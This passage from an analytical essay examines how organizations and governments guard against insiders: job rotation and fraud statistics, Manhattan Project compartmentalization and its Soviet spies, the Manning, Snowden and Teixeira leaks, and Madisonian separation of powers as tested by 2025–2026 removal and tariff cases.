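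Abbink's officials started each round as strangers, but a real ministry can't arrange that. A departing customs officer can introduce the importers to the next one and explain the usual terms. Rotation also gives power to whoever decides the postings. Regular transfers helped to keep corruption going in a South Indian irrigation service that the political scientist Robert Wade described in 1982. Engineers there paid politicians and superiors for lucrative posts. They knew they would soon have to move, so they hurried to recover the money from farmers and contractors.

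The best field evidence comes from *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2010), in which Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini studied loan officers at the Argentine branch of an American bank. Each officer lent to a set of companies and also reported how likely those companies were to repay, so an officer who had made a bad loan had a reason to keep quiet about it. The bank normally moved officers to new borrowers after three years. As the move approached, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. Officers apparently preferred admitting a problem themselves to having a successor discover it.

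In the bank study, the benefit came before anybody moved and didn't require breaking up a corrupt friendship, so the mechanism is different from Abbink's. It depends on the successor being competent enough to find the problem and having no reason to cover for the person who left.

The main drawback of rotation is lost expertise. If a job takes a year to learn and people move every three years, learners hold a third of the posts at any time, or half if people move every two years. This is a particular problem for oversight, since a newcomer may not recognize a wrong procedure or a false account. In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) compared American companies that regulators had cited for fraudulent accounts with similar companies that had not been cited. They found that fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years with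 a client, and found no sign that it became more likely when the auditor stayed for a long time. Companies with something to hide may also be more likely to change auditors, so inexperience may not be the whole explanation.

Mandatory leave is a cheaper version of the same idea. American bank supervisors recommend that employees in sensitive positions take at least two consecutive weeks off each year while somebody else does their work. Many frauds need constant upkeep, such as moving money between accounts to cover a gap, and a stand-in may notice when the upkeep stops. The bank keeps its experienced employee, but the employee also keeps the relationships built on the job, so leave is better at exposing a lone embezzler than at breaking up a ring.

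### What workplace fraud cases can and cannot show

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys fraud investigators every two years. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), each respondent described the largest workplace fraud case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The report covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories.

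Almost half of the cases involved more than one person. The median loss was $55,000 for a lone fraudster, $125,000 for two people and $324,000 for three or more. That is $62,500 per person for a pair, not much more than for somebody working alone, and $108,000 per person if the larger group had three members. The larger groups seem to have stolen more than their members would have separately, which fits the idea that they could get around controls that stop one or two people.

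But the larger losses in group frauds may have other causes. A larger sum may attract more people, or take more people to steal. Senior people may also find it easier to recruit helpers, and frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. If executives are more common in the large groups, some of the apparent effect of collusion is due to rank.

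In the same data, the 27 percent of organizations that had job rotation or mandatory vacations lost a median of $65,000 to frauds that lasted 8 months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months for the others. ACFE also lists refusal to take vacations among the warning signs with the highest losses, at a median of $250,000.

But all 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower losses. Organizations with a code of conduct lost half as much as those without one, a slightly bigger difference than for rotation. A code is unlikely to have that large an effect by itself. More likely, well-run organizations tend to have codes, rotation, surprise audits and competent managers all at once, and the survey compares each control separately without adjusting for the rest. Organization size also confounds the comparison, since 32 percent of organizations with at least 100 employees had rotation or mandatory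 leave, against 8 percent of smaller ones. And because the survey counts rotation and mandatory leave as one control, nobody can tell which of them matters.

Every organization in the sample had suffered a fraud that somebody discovered and investigated, so the data cannot show how many frauds rotation prevented. If rotation stopped a lot of petty theft, the remaining cases would be more serious, and the median loss would make rotation look worse than it is. Successful collusion is also the fraud least likely to reach an investigator, so its true cost could be higher or lower than these figures suggest.

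A company with many branches could better measure the effect of rotating staff by choosing at random which branches begin doing it, then comparing losses over several years. Discovered losses would probably rise at first in the rotating branches, as newcomers find frauds that were already there.

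## Does dividing knowledge stop insiders, from the Manhattan Project to Snowden?

Compartmentalization can still limit the damage when the people checking each other collude, because they cannot betray secrets they never learned. Preventing the loss matters more for secrets than for money, because a bank can sometimes recover stolen funds, but a government cannot make a rival forget a bomb design, even if it punishes the spy.

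Dividing knowledge into compartments limits what an insider can betray. Whatever their motives, members cannot reveal information they have no access to, but they can leak anything in their own compartment at any time. Only loyalty or fear of prison restrains them. The protection therefore depends on how much each compartment holds and how many people have access to several.

### How Groves divided the Manhattan Project

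During the Second World War, General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the US Army's program to build an atomic bomb. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* quotes two basic rules from the project's regulations. People could have classified information only if they needed it to do their jobs, and only as much of it as the job required. Supervisors were to organize employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work.

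The Army applied the same idea to factories. It split up blueprints so that no single person could tell from them what a plant was for, and told plant managers to spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at one uranium plant in Tennessee received a plausible but false account of what they were making. The historian Alex Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1 percent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that its goal was an atomic weapon (Shapin 2021, *Loose Talk*).

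Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", but he also valued it as a way to manage people. He thought it made them "stick to their knitting" and reminded them that the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy their curiosity. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he wanted as much control as possible over the scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He first planned to make them uniformed officers, and gave that up only when many prospective recruits objected.

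He also kept the secret from Congress. Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that project leaders thought the Germans probably couldn't stop the work even if they knew about the bomb, whereas Congress could stop it by cutting off the money or forcing a public debate. By the end of 1944 the War Department had briefed seven congressional leaders, who steered the funding through without telling their colleagues what it was for. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to fight the budget unless someone told him the secret. The secretary of war talked him out of it by promising a visit to some of the sites, and Engel and four other members toured the Tennessee works in May.

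Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project weakened another safeguard, the legislature's control of spending, and made Groves more powerful. The Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes him as the only person who knew about the entire project, and nobody could travel between its sites without his permission. Compartmentalization also kept most of the people who might have questioned him from learning enough to do so.

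The Manhattan Project used colored badges to show how much each worker was allowed to know. According to the Nuclear Museum, construction workers, metalworkers and junior engineers usually wore red or blue badges and learned only what their own tasks required. Leading scientists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was a bomb. At Los Alamos, people with white badges could also attend lectures where the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, discussed progress and unsolved problems.

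### The exception at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer told Groves that the laboratory would make technical progress only if its scientists could talk freely across specialties. In June 1943 he issued rules that Wellerstein describes as a middle ground between the complete exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's compartmentalization. Anyone could see a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could grant access to particular information, and division leaders could recommend general access for anyone with a clearance. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, though he urged people to think before they spoke.

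The laboratory also began a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that it ranged too widely over the project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientific staff and keep out technicians. Scientists at Los Alamos could now share information across the laboratory, while technicians were still limited to narrow parts of the work.

Groves restricted the flow of information between Los Alamos and the project's other sites much more tightly than within the laboratory. He forbade discussion at Los Alamos of production schedules and of engineering details at the other sites, although the Department of Energy calls such information vital to the laboratory. A written agreement on exchanges with the project's Chicago laboratory named the people who could share information, specified how, and barred several subjects. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer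 or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person.

Dividing knowledge could not restrict Oppenheimer, because his job was to oversee the whole laboratory. He had given money to Communist-supported causes, and an Army counterintelligence officer reported in June 1943 that he might still have ties to the party. Groves ordered his clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later explained that he had judged Oppenheimer to be fundamentally loyal, so for the person with the widest view of the work, he relied on choosing someone he trusted. He also had counterintelligence agents accompany Oppenheimer almost continuously as bodyguards, and the officer who doubted Oppenheimer had suggested that such guards could also keep a check on him.

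### Leaks, suspects and spies

According to the project's official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, agents handled over 1,500 cases in which classified information had reached unauthorized people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. One inquiry began after sermons by Protestant ministers in the South compared the energy in uranium-235 with the greater power of God. Agents traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

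These figures count investigations, so they measure the agents' effort better than they measure how much an enemy learned. A single undetected spy could do more damage than all 1,500 leaks. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, describes a page from the history whose writers mistakenly believed in 1944 that quick action had stopped every spy from passing on anything substantial. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, points out that Groves's security forces did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos, despite all their eavesdropping and mail-reading.

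Investigators did better at the project's laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, where they broke up Soviet espionage, usually because the FBI or the Army was already watching the Soviet officers and Communist organizers whom the suspects went to meet. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, the historian John Earl Haynes explains that officials stopped the loss by removing suspects without waiting for enough evidence to hold a trial. The Army called up one Chicago chemist, Clarence Hiskey, and posted him to rural Canada.

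The spies at Los Alamos used couriers who attracted less notice, and Army counterintelligence was more worried about Germany. Compartments did not help agents find these spies, because a spy who reads only what the job requires looks like any other employee. Any benefit from compartments therefore had to come from limiting how much each spy could give away.

### What each spy could reach

Historians have identified four wartime Soviet spies at Los Alamos. Because their jobs differed so much, their cases provide a rough test of dividing knowledge.

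Klaus Fuchs, a senior theoretical physicist, came to the project with a British delegation. According to *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020), he could attend meetings across divisions as a member of the scientific staff, and he knew something about the work of every major part of the laboratory. He also helped develop implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates.

Before moving to Los Alamos, Fuchs had worked on the design of a uranium enrichment plant. Groves could forbid talk about that plant at Los Alamos, but Fuchs already knew about it. Moving people between posts may break up corrupt friendships, but it also carries knowledge from one compartment to another. Compartmentalization did work in one respect. Shapin writes that Fuchs seems to have known little about how the project produced plutonium.

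Theodore Hall, a junior scientist, decided to spy at 19. He worked on implosion experiments, and the Nuclear Museum's *Theodore Hall* reports that he passed on details of the implosion bomb and of several ways to purify plutonium. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, was on a team that made molds for the bomb's explosive charges. The Nuclear Museum's *Espionage* (2014) describes his main contribution as a spy as a crude sketch and twelve pages of notes on the implosion bomb.

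The public knew only about Fuchs and Greenglass until 1995, when a third spy was revealed. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified a fourth, Oscar Seborer, an Army technician who worked on the circuit that fired the bomb's detonators. Nobody has found a record of what he passed on. In 2020 the *New York Times* suggested that he had probably known more than the other three. Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, disagrees, because a technician would have found it very hard to get important documents from other groups and probably impossible to get design records from other divisions. Carr thinks the information Seborer could get was about as valuable as Greenglass's.

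Spies with more access therefore seem to have done more damage. Carr and McGehee (2021) conclude in *The fourth atomic spy* that Fuchs's information was almost certainly the most useful to the Soviet program. But Fuchs was also a far better physicist than Greenglass and would have learned more from the same documents, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of access from that of expertise.

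Cleverness matters because a compartment limits what its members are told, but they can work out more for themselves, and better reasoners can get further with the same material. In 1956 the laboratory's security chief wrote that anyone with even a limited knowledge of nuclear physics could have deduced the principle of implosion from what was available in Seborer's last division. Wellerstein describes how seven visiting Indian scientists alarmed the project's security officers in 1945 by asking to tour the uranium works in Tennessee. The visitors said they had worked out for themselves that the United States was making a bomb.

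### Putting the pieces back together

Compartments limit what one spy can reveal, but an intelligence service can collect partial views from several spies, and these can be worth more together than separately. Haynes calls the senior scientist, the junior scientist and the machinist a "perfect combination" for Soviet intelligence, which could compare their reports to check whether any of them was exaggerating or feeding it false information.

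The Soviets also compartmentalized their spy networks, and their one serious lapse shows how much protection this can give. Intelligence services try not to let one courier know two agents at the same place, but in 1945 the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, was short of people and sent Harry Gold to both Fuchs and Greenglass. When Fuchs confessed in 1950, his description led the FBI to Gold. Gold led it to Greenglass, who named his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, the head of a large spy ring. Hall had used a different courier, so Gold could not testify against him, and the United States never charged him.

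How much the stolen information helped is less certain. Haynes argues that the Soviets learned which methods worked and avoided the Americans' dead ends, so they built a bomb much faster and more cheaply than they could have alone. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to measure, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen material and repeated the work themselves. He adds that most of the labor in building a bomb goes into making the uranium or plutonium, which the Soviets largely had to work out on their own.

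### What secrecy cost the work

The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartments had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. He said scientists had failed to see that they could produce enough uranium-235, because the two halves of the answer "were in a different compartment". Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after about a month and compared the policy to working with three hands tied behind his back. James Franck was milder, saying in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be unrelenting about secrecy but that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

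Groves claimed instead that compartments "greatly improved overall efficiency". The physicist Richard Feynman later told two stories that count against this claim. In one, a visitor from Los Alamos found workers in Tennessee handling dangerous quantities of uranium solution, because nobody had told them that water makes a chain reaction easier to start. The Army had to share part of the secret to keep the plant safe.

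In the other, young soldiers at Los Alamos ran calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they solved nine in three months, nine times the rate. Feynman was a practiced storyteller and the group was also gaining experience, so learning the purpose probably doesn't account for all of the reported speedup. Even so, people who understand the purpose of a task can find shortcuts that people following instructions would miss.

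Historians disagree about Groves as well. Isenstein (1995), in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, notes that most secondary accounts portray him as a small-minded Army bureaucrat. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, views him more favorably, as someone who understood that the scientists were crucial but that their work was only one of many parts the project needed.

The disagreement matters for Szilard's estimate because, if the schedule depended on the factories, losing a few months in a laboratory might not have delayed the bomb. But Szilard was complaining about the decision to build those factories, and a delay there would have delayed everything after it. His estimate can't be tested, and he was not a neutral witness, since he had fought with Groves throughout the war.

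### From "need to know" to "need to share"

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated almost all information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it. After Britain arrested Fuchs in 1950, American officials tightened political vetting and compartments. Shapin argues that this endangered the weapons program just as it turned to the hydrogen bomb and needed all the talented people it could get. Officials also guarded the Army's project to decode Soviet intelligence messages so closely that they did not tell President Harry Truman about it, although Soviet spies had already told Moscow.

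The September 11 attacks pushed policy toward sharing intelligence more widely. According to the 9/11 commission's 2004 report, the CIA knew by March 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had flown to Los Angeles. It also knew that his companion Khalid al-Mihdhar had a US visa. It did not have them put on a watchlist until August 2001, and the two men later helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

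That same August, an FBI agent on a related criminal case asked to join the search for al-Mihdhar. Headquarters refused, citing the rules that separated intelligence from criminal investigations. The commission found that officials had misunderstood those rules, which allowed him to take part. Officials could expect punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little, so they had a strong incentive to read the rules strictly.

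The commission also criticized the logic of "need to know," which assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The managers of a bomb project often can, because they know who is building what, but analysts looking for an unknown plot usually can't. The commission wanted agencies to replace their "need to know" culture with a "need to share" one.

The State Department was among the agencies that shared more, and it put many of its diplomatic cables on a secret-level network that the military used. Hundreds of thousands of people had access to that network. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 cables and several hundred thousand military reports from it. She carried some of the files out on a disc labeled as a Lady Gaga album and gave the cables and reports to WikiLeaks, a website that published them.

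Manning worked in a compartment so large that she did not need to break into another. As a junior analyst in Baghdad, she could read cables from embassies all over the world. The Army arrested her only after she told a stranger online what she had done and the stranger reported her. The State Department then disconnected its cable database from the network, which protected the cables but also took them away from the soldiers and analysts who had been using them properly.

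### Why administrators see so much

Edward Snowden had a different kind of access because he was a system administrator for much of his time in Hawaii, where he worked for contractors to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Administrators create accounts, set permissions, make backups and move files between servers. A computer network separates compartments largely through a list of who may open which file, and administrators maintain that list. If an agency took away this power, nobody could fix the system when it broke.

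An insider's job can also make theft look like routine work. NSA officials told NPR in 2013 that Snowden's work had included moving sensitive documents to more secure places, so nobody was surprised to see him copying them. The *New York Times* reported that he had used an inexpensive automated program to collect files, and that his office in Hawaii lacked monitoring tools already in use at the agency's headquarters.

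According to a 2014 NSA memo, a colleague typed a password into Snowden's computer, where Snowden captured it and used it to reach more material. Snowden had already denied stealing any passwords. If the memo is right, the colleague's help gave him access that his own account did not have.

The numbers in this case are easy to confuse, because they count different things:

- **What he could reach.** Nobody has published a total. The nearest figures cover files that he opened or scanned. Officials told the *New York Times* in early 2014 that he had accessed about 1.7 million. Keith Alexander, who had just retired as NSA director, said that May that Snowden had "touched" more than a million documents.
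- **What he took.** The House intelligence committee said in 2016 that he had removed about 1.5 million documents. Snowden told the journalist James Bamford that he had taken far fewer than officials claimed. Alexander admitted in the same 2014 interview that nobody really knew.
- **What he gave to journalists.** Alexander's estimate in 2013 was between 50,000 and 200,000 documents. Alan Rusbridger, then editor of the *Guardian*, told a British parliamentary committee that his newspaper had seen about 58,000.
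- **What the public saw.** Rusbridger said in December 2013 that the *Guardian* had published 26 of those 58,000 documents. Other outlets published many more in later years, though still a small fraction of the larger totals.

The amount of material Snowden could reach is a more useful measure of compartments than the amount he gave to journalists or the amount the public saw, because compartments are meant to limit access. The public saw less than he gave to journalists because editors chose what to publish, a check that would not have applied if a spy had sold the same files.

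Alexander's uncertainty also shows how limiting access helps in assessing a leak. Greenglass's job gave the Manhattan Project's historians a fair idea of the most he could have known. The NSA could not set such a low upper limit for Snowden, so it had to treat a huge number of documents as possibly lost, whether or not he had taken them.

### The arithmetic of compartments

Suppose that a fraction *a* of an agency's staff can see everything, and that everyone else sees just one of *n* equally valuable compartments. If a traitor is equally likely to be any member of staff, the average share of the agency's secrets within that traitor's reach is

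*a* + (1 − *a*)/*n*.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 people, 50 of them administrators with access to everything, so *a* is 0.05. Without compartments, any traitor can reach all of the secrets. With 20 compartments, the average share a traitor can reach drops to just under 10 percent. Administrators are 5 percent of the staff but account for about half of that average.

Dividing the work into 100 compartments lowers the average only to about 6 percent, and administrators then account for 84 percent of it. Adding even more compartments can never bring the average below 5 percent. Keeping the original 20 compartments but reducing the number of administrators from 50 to five would lower it to about 5.5 percent. That is slightly better than using 100 compartments, and it doesn't further separate people who may need to talk.

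Some compartments hold more valuable secrets than others, and traitors are not spread randomly among them. A spy who wants to do as much damage as possible will look for a post with broad access, so those posts are more dangerous than the average suggests. An agency can encrypt files so that administrators can move them without reading them, but then someone has to manage the encryption keys.

### The NSA brings in a second person

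Alexander told Congress in June 2013 that the NSA would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators, the job Snowden had held. The agency had roughly 1,000 of them, most of whom were contractors. In August he said the agency planned to cut their number by about 90 percent and automate much of their work.

In a 2016 audit that the *New York Times* obtained in 2017, the Defense Department's inspector general examined seven of the NSA's new measures on privileged access. The NSA had at least partly carried out four, including two-person control over entry to data centers and machine rooms, but it did not consistently lock its server racks. It had not fully introduced software to monitor its most privileged users or effectively reduced their number. Officials could not reliably establish how many such users there had been in 2013.

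In a report covering the six months to March 2018, the NSA's own inspector general found that the agency still had not properly put two-person access controls in place for its data centers and equipment rooms, nearly five years after Alexander's promise. The public versions of these audits don't explain the delay, but a two-person rule requires twice as many administrators for each task, and the agency was also trying to employ fewer of them.

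A second person at the door of a machine room can't see what an administrator copies from a desk elsewhere. A partner at the same screen would have to understand each command as the administrator typed it. The missile crews described earlier follow a short checklist that both officers know by heart, but administrators spend much of their time on faults nobody has seen before.

While the NSA was making these changes, a contractor named Harold Martin was still taking classified material home, as he had been for about twenty years. He continued until the FBI arrested him in August 2016. Prosecutors said agents had seized around 50 terabytes of data from him, though not all of it was classified.

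Jack Teixeira's case shows that other agencies had the same weakness. The FBI arrested Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, in April 2023 for posting classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, to an online chat group. His job was to keep the network running, which did not require reading the intelligence on it.

The Air Force inspector general found that Teixeira's unit had invited its technicians to intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The inspector general also found that the briefings gave them more secret detail than they needed for that purpose and left people unsure when to question somebody's need to know. Feynman's soldiers at Los Alamos had worked better for knowing what their calculations were for, but they had only needed to be told that they were helping to build a bomb.

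Supervisors caught Teixeira taking notes on classified material in September 2022 and told him to stop, and he received another warning the next month. The inspector general concluded that some members of the unit knew enough to report him to security officials but chose not to, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. He also worked with little supervision on night shifts.

Some of the people who can see across compartments have the job of protecting the secrets inside them. In 1985 Aldrich Ames ran a CIA branch that looked for signs of enemy spying on the agency's Soviet operations, so he had to know about most of them. He sold the KGB the names of nearly all the agency's Soviet agents, and the Soviet Union executed at least nine of them. Smaller compartments would have reduced what an ordinary CIA officer could sell, but not by much what Ames could sell, unless the agency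 had also divided his job. Dividing it would have left no single person able to compare the cases and notice that they were all failing at once.

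## Why does separation of powers need rivals as well as rules?

A government can divide authority as well as secrets by giving different people the powers to make laws, enforce them and judge cases, but those who hold one power may try to take over the other two. James Madison considered how to prevent that in *The Federalist* 47 to 51, five essays he published in early 1788.

### From parchment barriers to rival ambitions

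Critics of the proposed Constitution complained that it mixed powers it should have kept apart. The president could veto bills, for example, and the Senate would vote on appointments. Madison agreed in *The Federalist 47* that uniting legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands would be tyranny, but he thought some overlap was necessary because a branch with no part in another's work has no way to obstruct it.

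In *The Federalist 48*, Madison used the experience of the states to explain why written limits, which he called "parchment barriers," do not hold by themselves. Virginia's constitution required the branches to stay separate, yet its legislature had often decided disputes that belonged in court. Pennsylvania's elected Council of Censors, which reviewed whether officials had followed the state constitution, found that the legislature had flagrantly violated it.

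Madison next considered letting the public settle such disputes, through special conventions or through regular reviews like Pennsylvania's. He doubted that either would be impartial. Legislators had many friends and much influence, so they would probably win seats on the body that judged them. Some leading members of Pennsylvania's council had served in the government they were reviewing, and the council split into the same two hostile parties on almost every question.

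In *The Federalist 51*, Madison proposed giving each branch the means to resist the others and its members a personal reason to use them. A senator who enjoys power should resent a president who makes the Senate unimportant, whether or not that senator cares about liberty. Madison gave the president a veto and split the legislature into two chambers because he thought that in a republic the legislature "necessarily predominates". The political scientist Steven Taylor, who quotes that line in Outside the Beltway's *On Angels, Ambition, and Institutions*, thinks Americans have forgotten it.

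### One dismissal, and who could have stopped it

In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Other bodies have several chances to prevent or reverse a dismissal like this:

1. Congress writes the law that creates the office. It had given the five commissioners seven-year terms and allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."
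2. The Senate votes on nominees, so a president who fires an official cannot permanently fill the seat alone.
3. The official can sue, and a judge can order the government to let that person keep working.
4. Higher courts can uphold that order, suspend it or throw it out.
5. Congress can hold hearings, cut budgets, refuse to confirm other nominees or impeach the president.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Trump told both commissioners that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse either of anything listed in the statute. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered the government not to interfere with her work. A divided appeals court refused to suspend the order, but the Supreme Court did so while it considered the case. Congress did not retaliate, and about three weeks after the dismissals the Senate confirmed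 Trump's nominee to another seat on the commission.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had allowed it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who carry out the laws must answer to the president so that the president can answer to voters. He cited Madison, who told Congress in 1789 that removal was part of the executive power and that a "chain of dependence" should run from the lowest officers up to the president and then to the community. But the founders were not united on this, as Alexander Hamilton had written in *The Federalist 77* that the president would need the Senate's consent to remove officers as well as to appoint them.

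The justices disagreed about which officeholder to worry about. The majority feared commissioners who use executive power without answering to anyone the voters chose, and who may end up taking direction from Congress. According to FBT Gibbons' *In Trump v. Slaughter, Supreme Court Issues Landmark Opinion Regarding Federal Agencies*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent objected that the decision dramatically increases presidential power. Both dangers are real, but a safeguard against a bad president has to work when the president is the problem, and this ruling removed such a safeguard. In December 2025, when an appeals court sided with Trump in a similar case, Judge Florence Pan warned in dissent that the court's reasoning would give the president control of about 33 previously independent agencies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit*.

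### When ambition belongs to the party

Madison would have expected Congress to defend its own statute. In a 2006 *Harvard Law Review* article, *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes explained why it often doesn't. Madison had tied politicians' ambition to the branch they served in, but Levinson and Pildes argue that it attaches to their party instead. A senator's career depends on party nominations, party donors and how voters feel about the party's label. The senator gains little from protecting the Senate's powers and may lose a lot if a president of the same party fails. The party that controls Congress therefore resists presidents from the other party and helps its own.

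The Constitution also makes it easy for a loyal minority to protect a president. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and convicting a president after impeachment takes two-thirds of the Senate. Any 34 of the 100 senators can therefore block both. In February 2021, 57 senators, including seven Republicans, voted to convict Trump over the attack on the Capitol, ten short of the number needed.

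Such cross-party votes have become harder to find. Pildes (2010), in *Why the Center Does Not Hold*, wrote that the two parties had not been so far apart since the late nineteenth century. Wald (2007), a retired federal appeals judge, offered another explanation: Congress was weak because it had let its working methods decay until it could not act together against an overbearing president even if it wanted to. If that were the only cause, Congress would be about equally weak against presidents of either party. But the House opened few serious investigations of Trump while Republicans ran it in 2017 and 2018, and Democrats impeached him twice after they took over. Party seems to explain more of the difference, although disorganization may limit what even a hostile Congress can achieve.

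Madison meant the separation of powers to work without relying on legislators' sense of duty. Some people blame its failures on the politicians rather than the theory. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) argues that members of Congress should defend their institution whoever is president, and that the separation of powers has broken down when they don't. This is a reasonable standard for judging legislators, but it doesn't give them a motive to defend Congress.

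Other rivals may make up for a compliant Congress. Voters often create a rival by dividing control of the government between the parties. One party held the presidency and both chambers in only about 14 of the 46 years from 1981 to 2026. Levinson and Pildes accept that checks revive when control is divided, though an opposition may also block good policies just to make the president look bad. But a president who wins big is likely to bring in a friendly Congress too, so this check is weakest against the strongest presidents.

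Federal judges serve for life and do not need another party nomination, so they are free to disappoint the president who chose them. States can also resist. Madison called federalism part of a "double security", and Jessica Bulman-Pozen's *Partisan Federalism* (2014) argues that parties make it work better, because a state run by the opposition has lawyers, money and a strong reason to fight. Neal Katyal's *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006) describes how career officials and overlapping agencies within the executive branch can slow a president down. These internal rivals know the most about what the government is doing, but they are also the easiest for a president to fire.

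Levinson and Pildes also suggested giving the opposition party more powers it can use by itself. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. A rule like that doesn't depend on anyone in the majority turning against their leader.

### Does politics do the work of law?

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that neither law nor rival branches do much to restrain a modern president. Congress is slow in a crisis and hands over broad powers in vague statutes, while judges hesitate to overrule an executive who knows more than they do. Posner and Vermeule think that laws Congress passed in the 1970s to control presidents' war and emergency powers have mostly failed.

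Posner and Vermeule argue that politics restrains presidents instead. A president needs votes, popularity and the cooperation of people who can withhold it, and a president nobody trusts gets less done. They also think American fears of tyranny are exaggerated, because dictatorship is rare in rich countries with educated voters.

Pildes replied in *Law and the President*, a 2012 review of the book, that law and politics don't work separately, because a president suffers politically when officials and the public believe the president has broken the law. President Harry Truman, for example, seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep production going during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him, as Good Authority recalls, and he gave the mills back. But Truman was also very unpopular by then, so the case doesn't clearly show whether law or politics made him comply. The 2026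 tariff ruling comes close to a better test, in which a president's legal position changes completely from one day to the next while the political position barely changes.

### Who checked whom in 2025 and 2026

Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress in these two years, and Republican presidents had appointed six of the nine Supreme Court justices. Levinson and Pildes's reasoning implies that Congress would do little to resist, and that most resistance would come from courts, states and people inside the government.

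Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse in federal agencies and report to both the agency and Congress. On January 24, 2025, Trump fired 17 of them, including those of all but two cabinet departments. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and he gave neither. Two senior senators, one from each party, wrote to ask for the reasons, but Congress did not force him to reinstate anyone.

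Eight of the inspectors sued. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she would not order their return. She ruled that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm and pointed out that he could simply fire them again (The Washington Times, 2025). The notice rule was a deterring safeguard that could have delayed a president who chose to obey it, but breaking it carried almost no penalty.

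Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, kept her job while her case continued, whereas Slaughter was locked out for most of hers. Trump tried to fire Cook in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. A district judge ordered that she stay in office during the case, and an appeals court refused to suspend the order. The government asked the Supreme Court to remove her in the meantime, but on the same day as the FTC ruling, the Court left her in place by 5–4. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer, according to ABA Journal.

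Judges are still working out how far the FTC ruling reaches. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman in New York rejected the administration's argument that the president's constitutional powers override the civil service law, which protects ordinary federal employees. Furman warned that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). The next month an appeals court heard arguments about dismissals at two obscure boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

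Trump's most expensive defeat in the courts was over tariffs. In 2025 he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law, to tax imports from almost every country. Small importers sued, and so did twelve states, all with Democratic attorneys general. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law did not let him impose tariffs. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the opinion distinguished the power to regulate imports from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the three justices appointed by Democrats (Lathrop GPM, *SCOTUS Opinion*), although Trump himself had appointed Gorsuch and Barrett.

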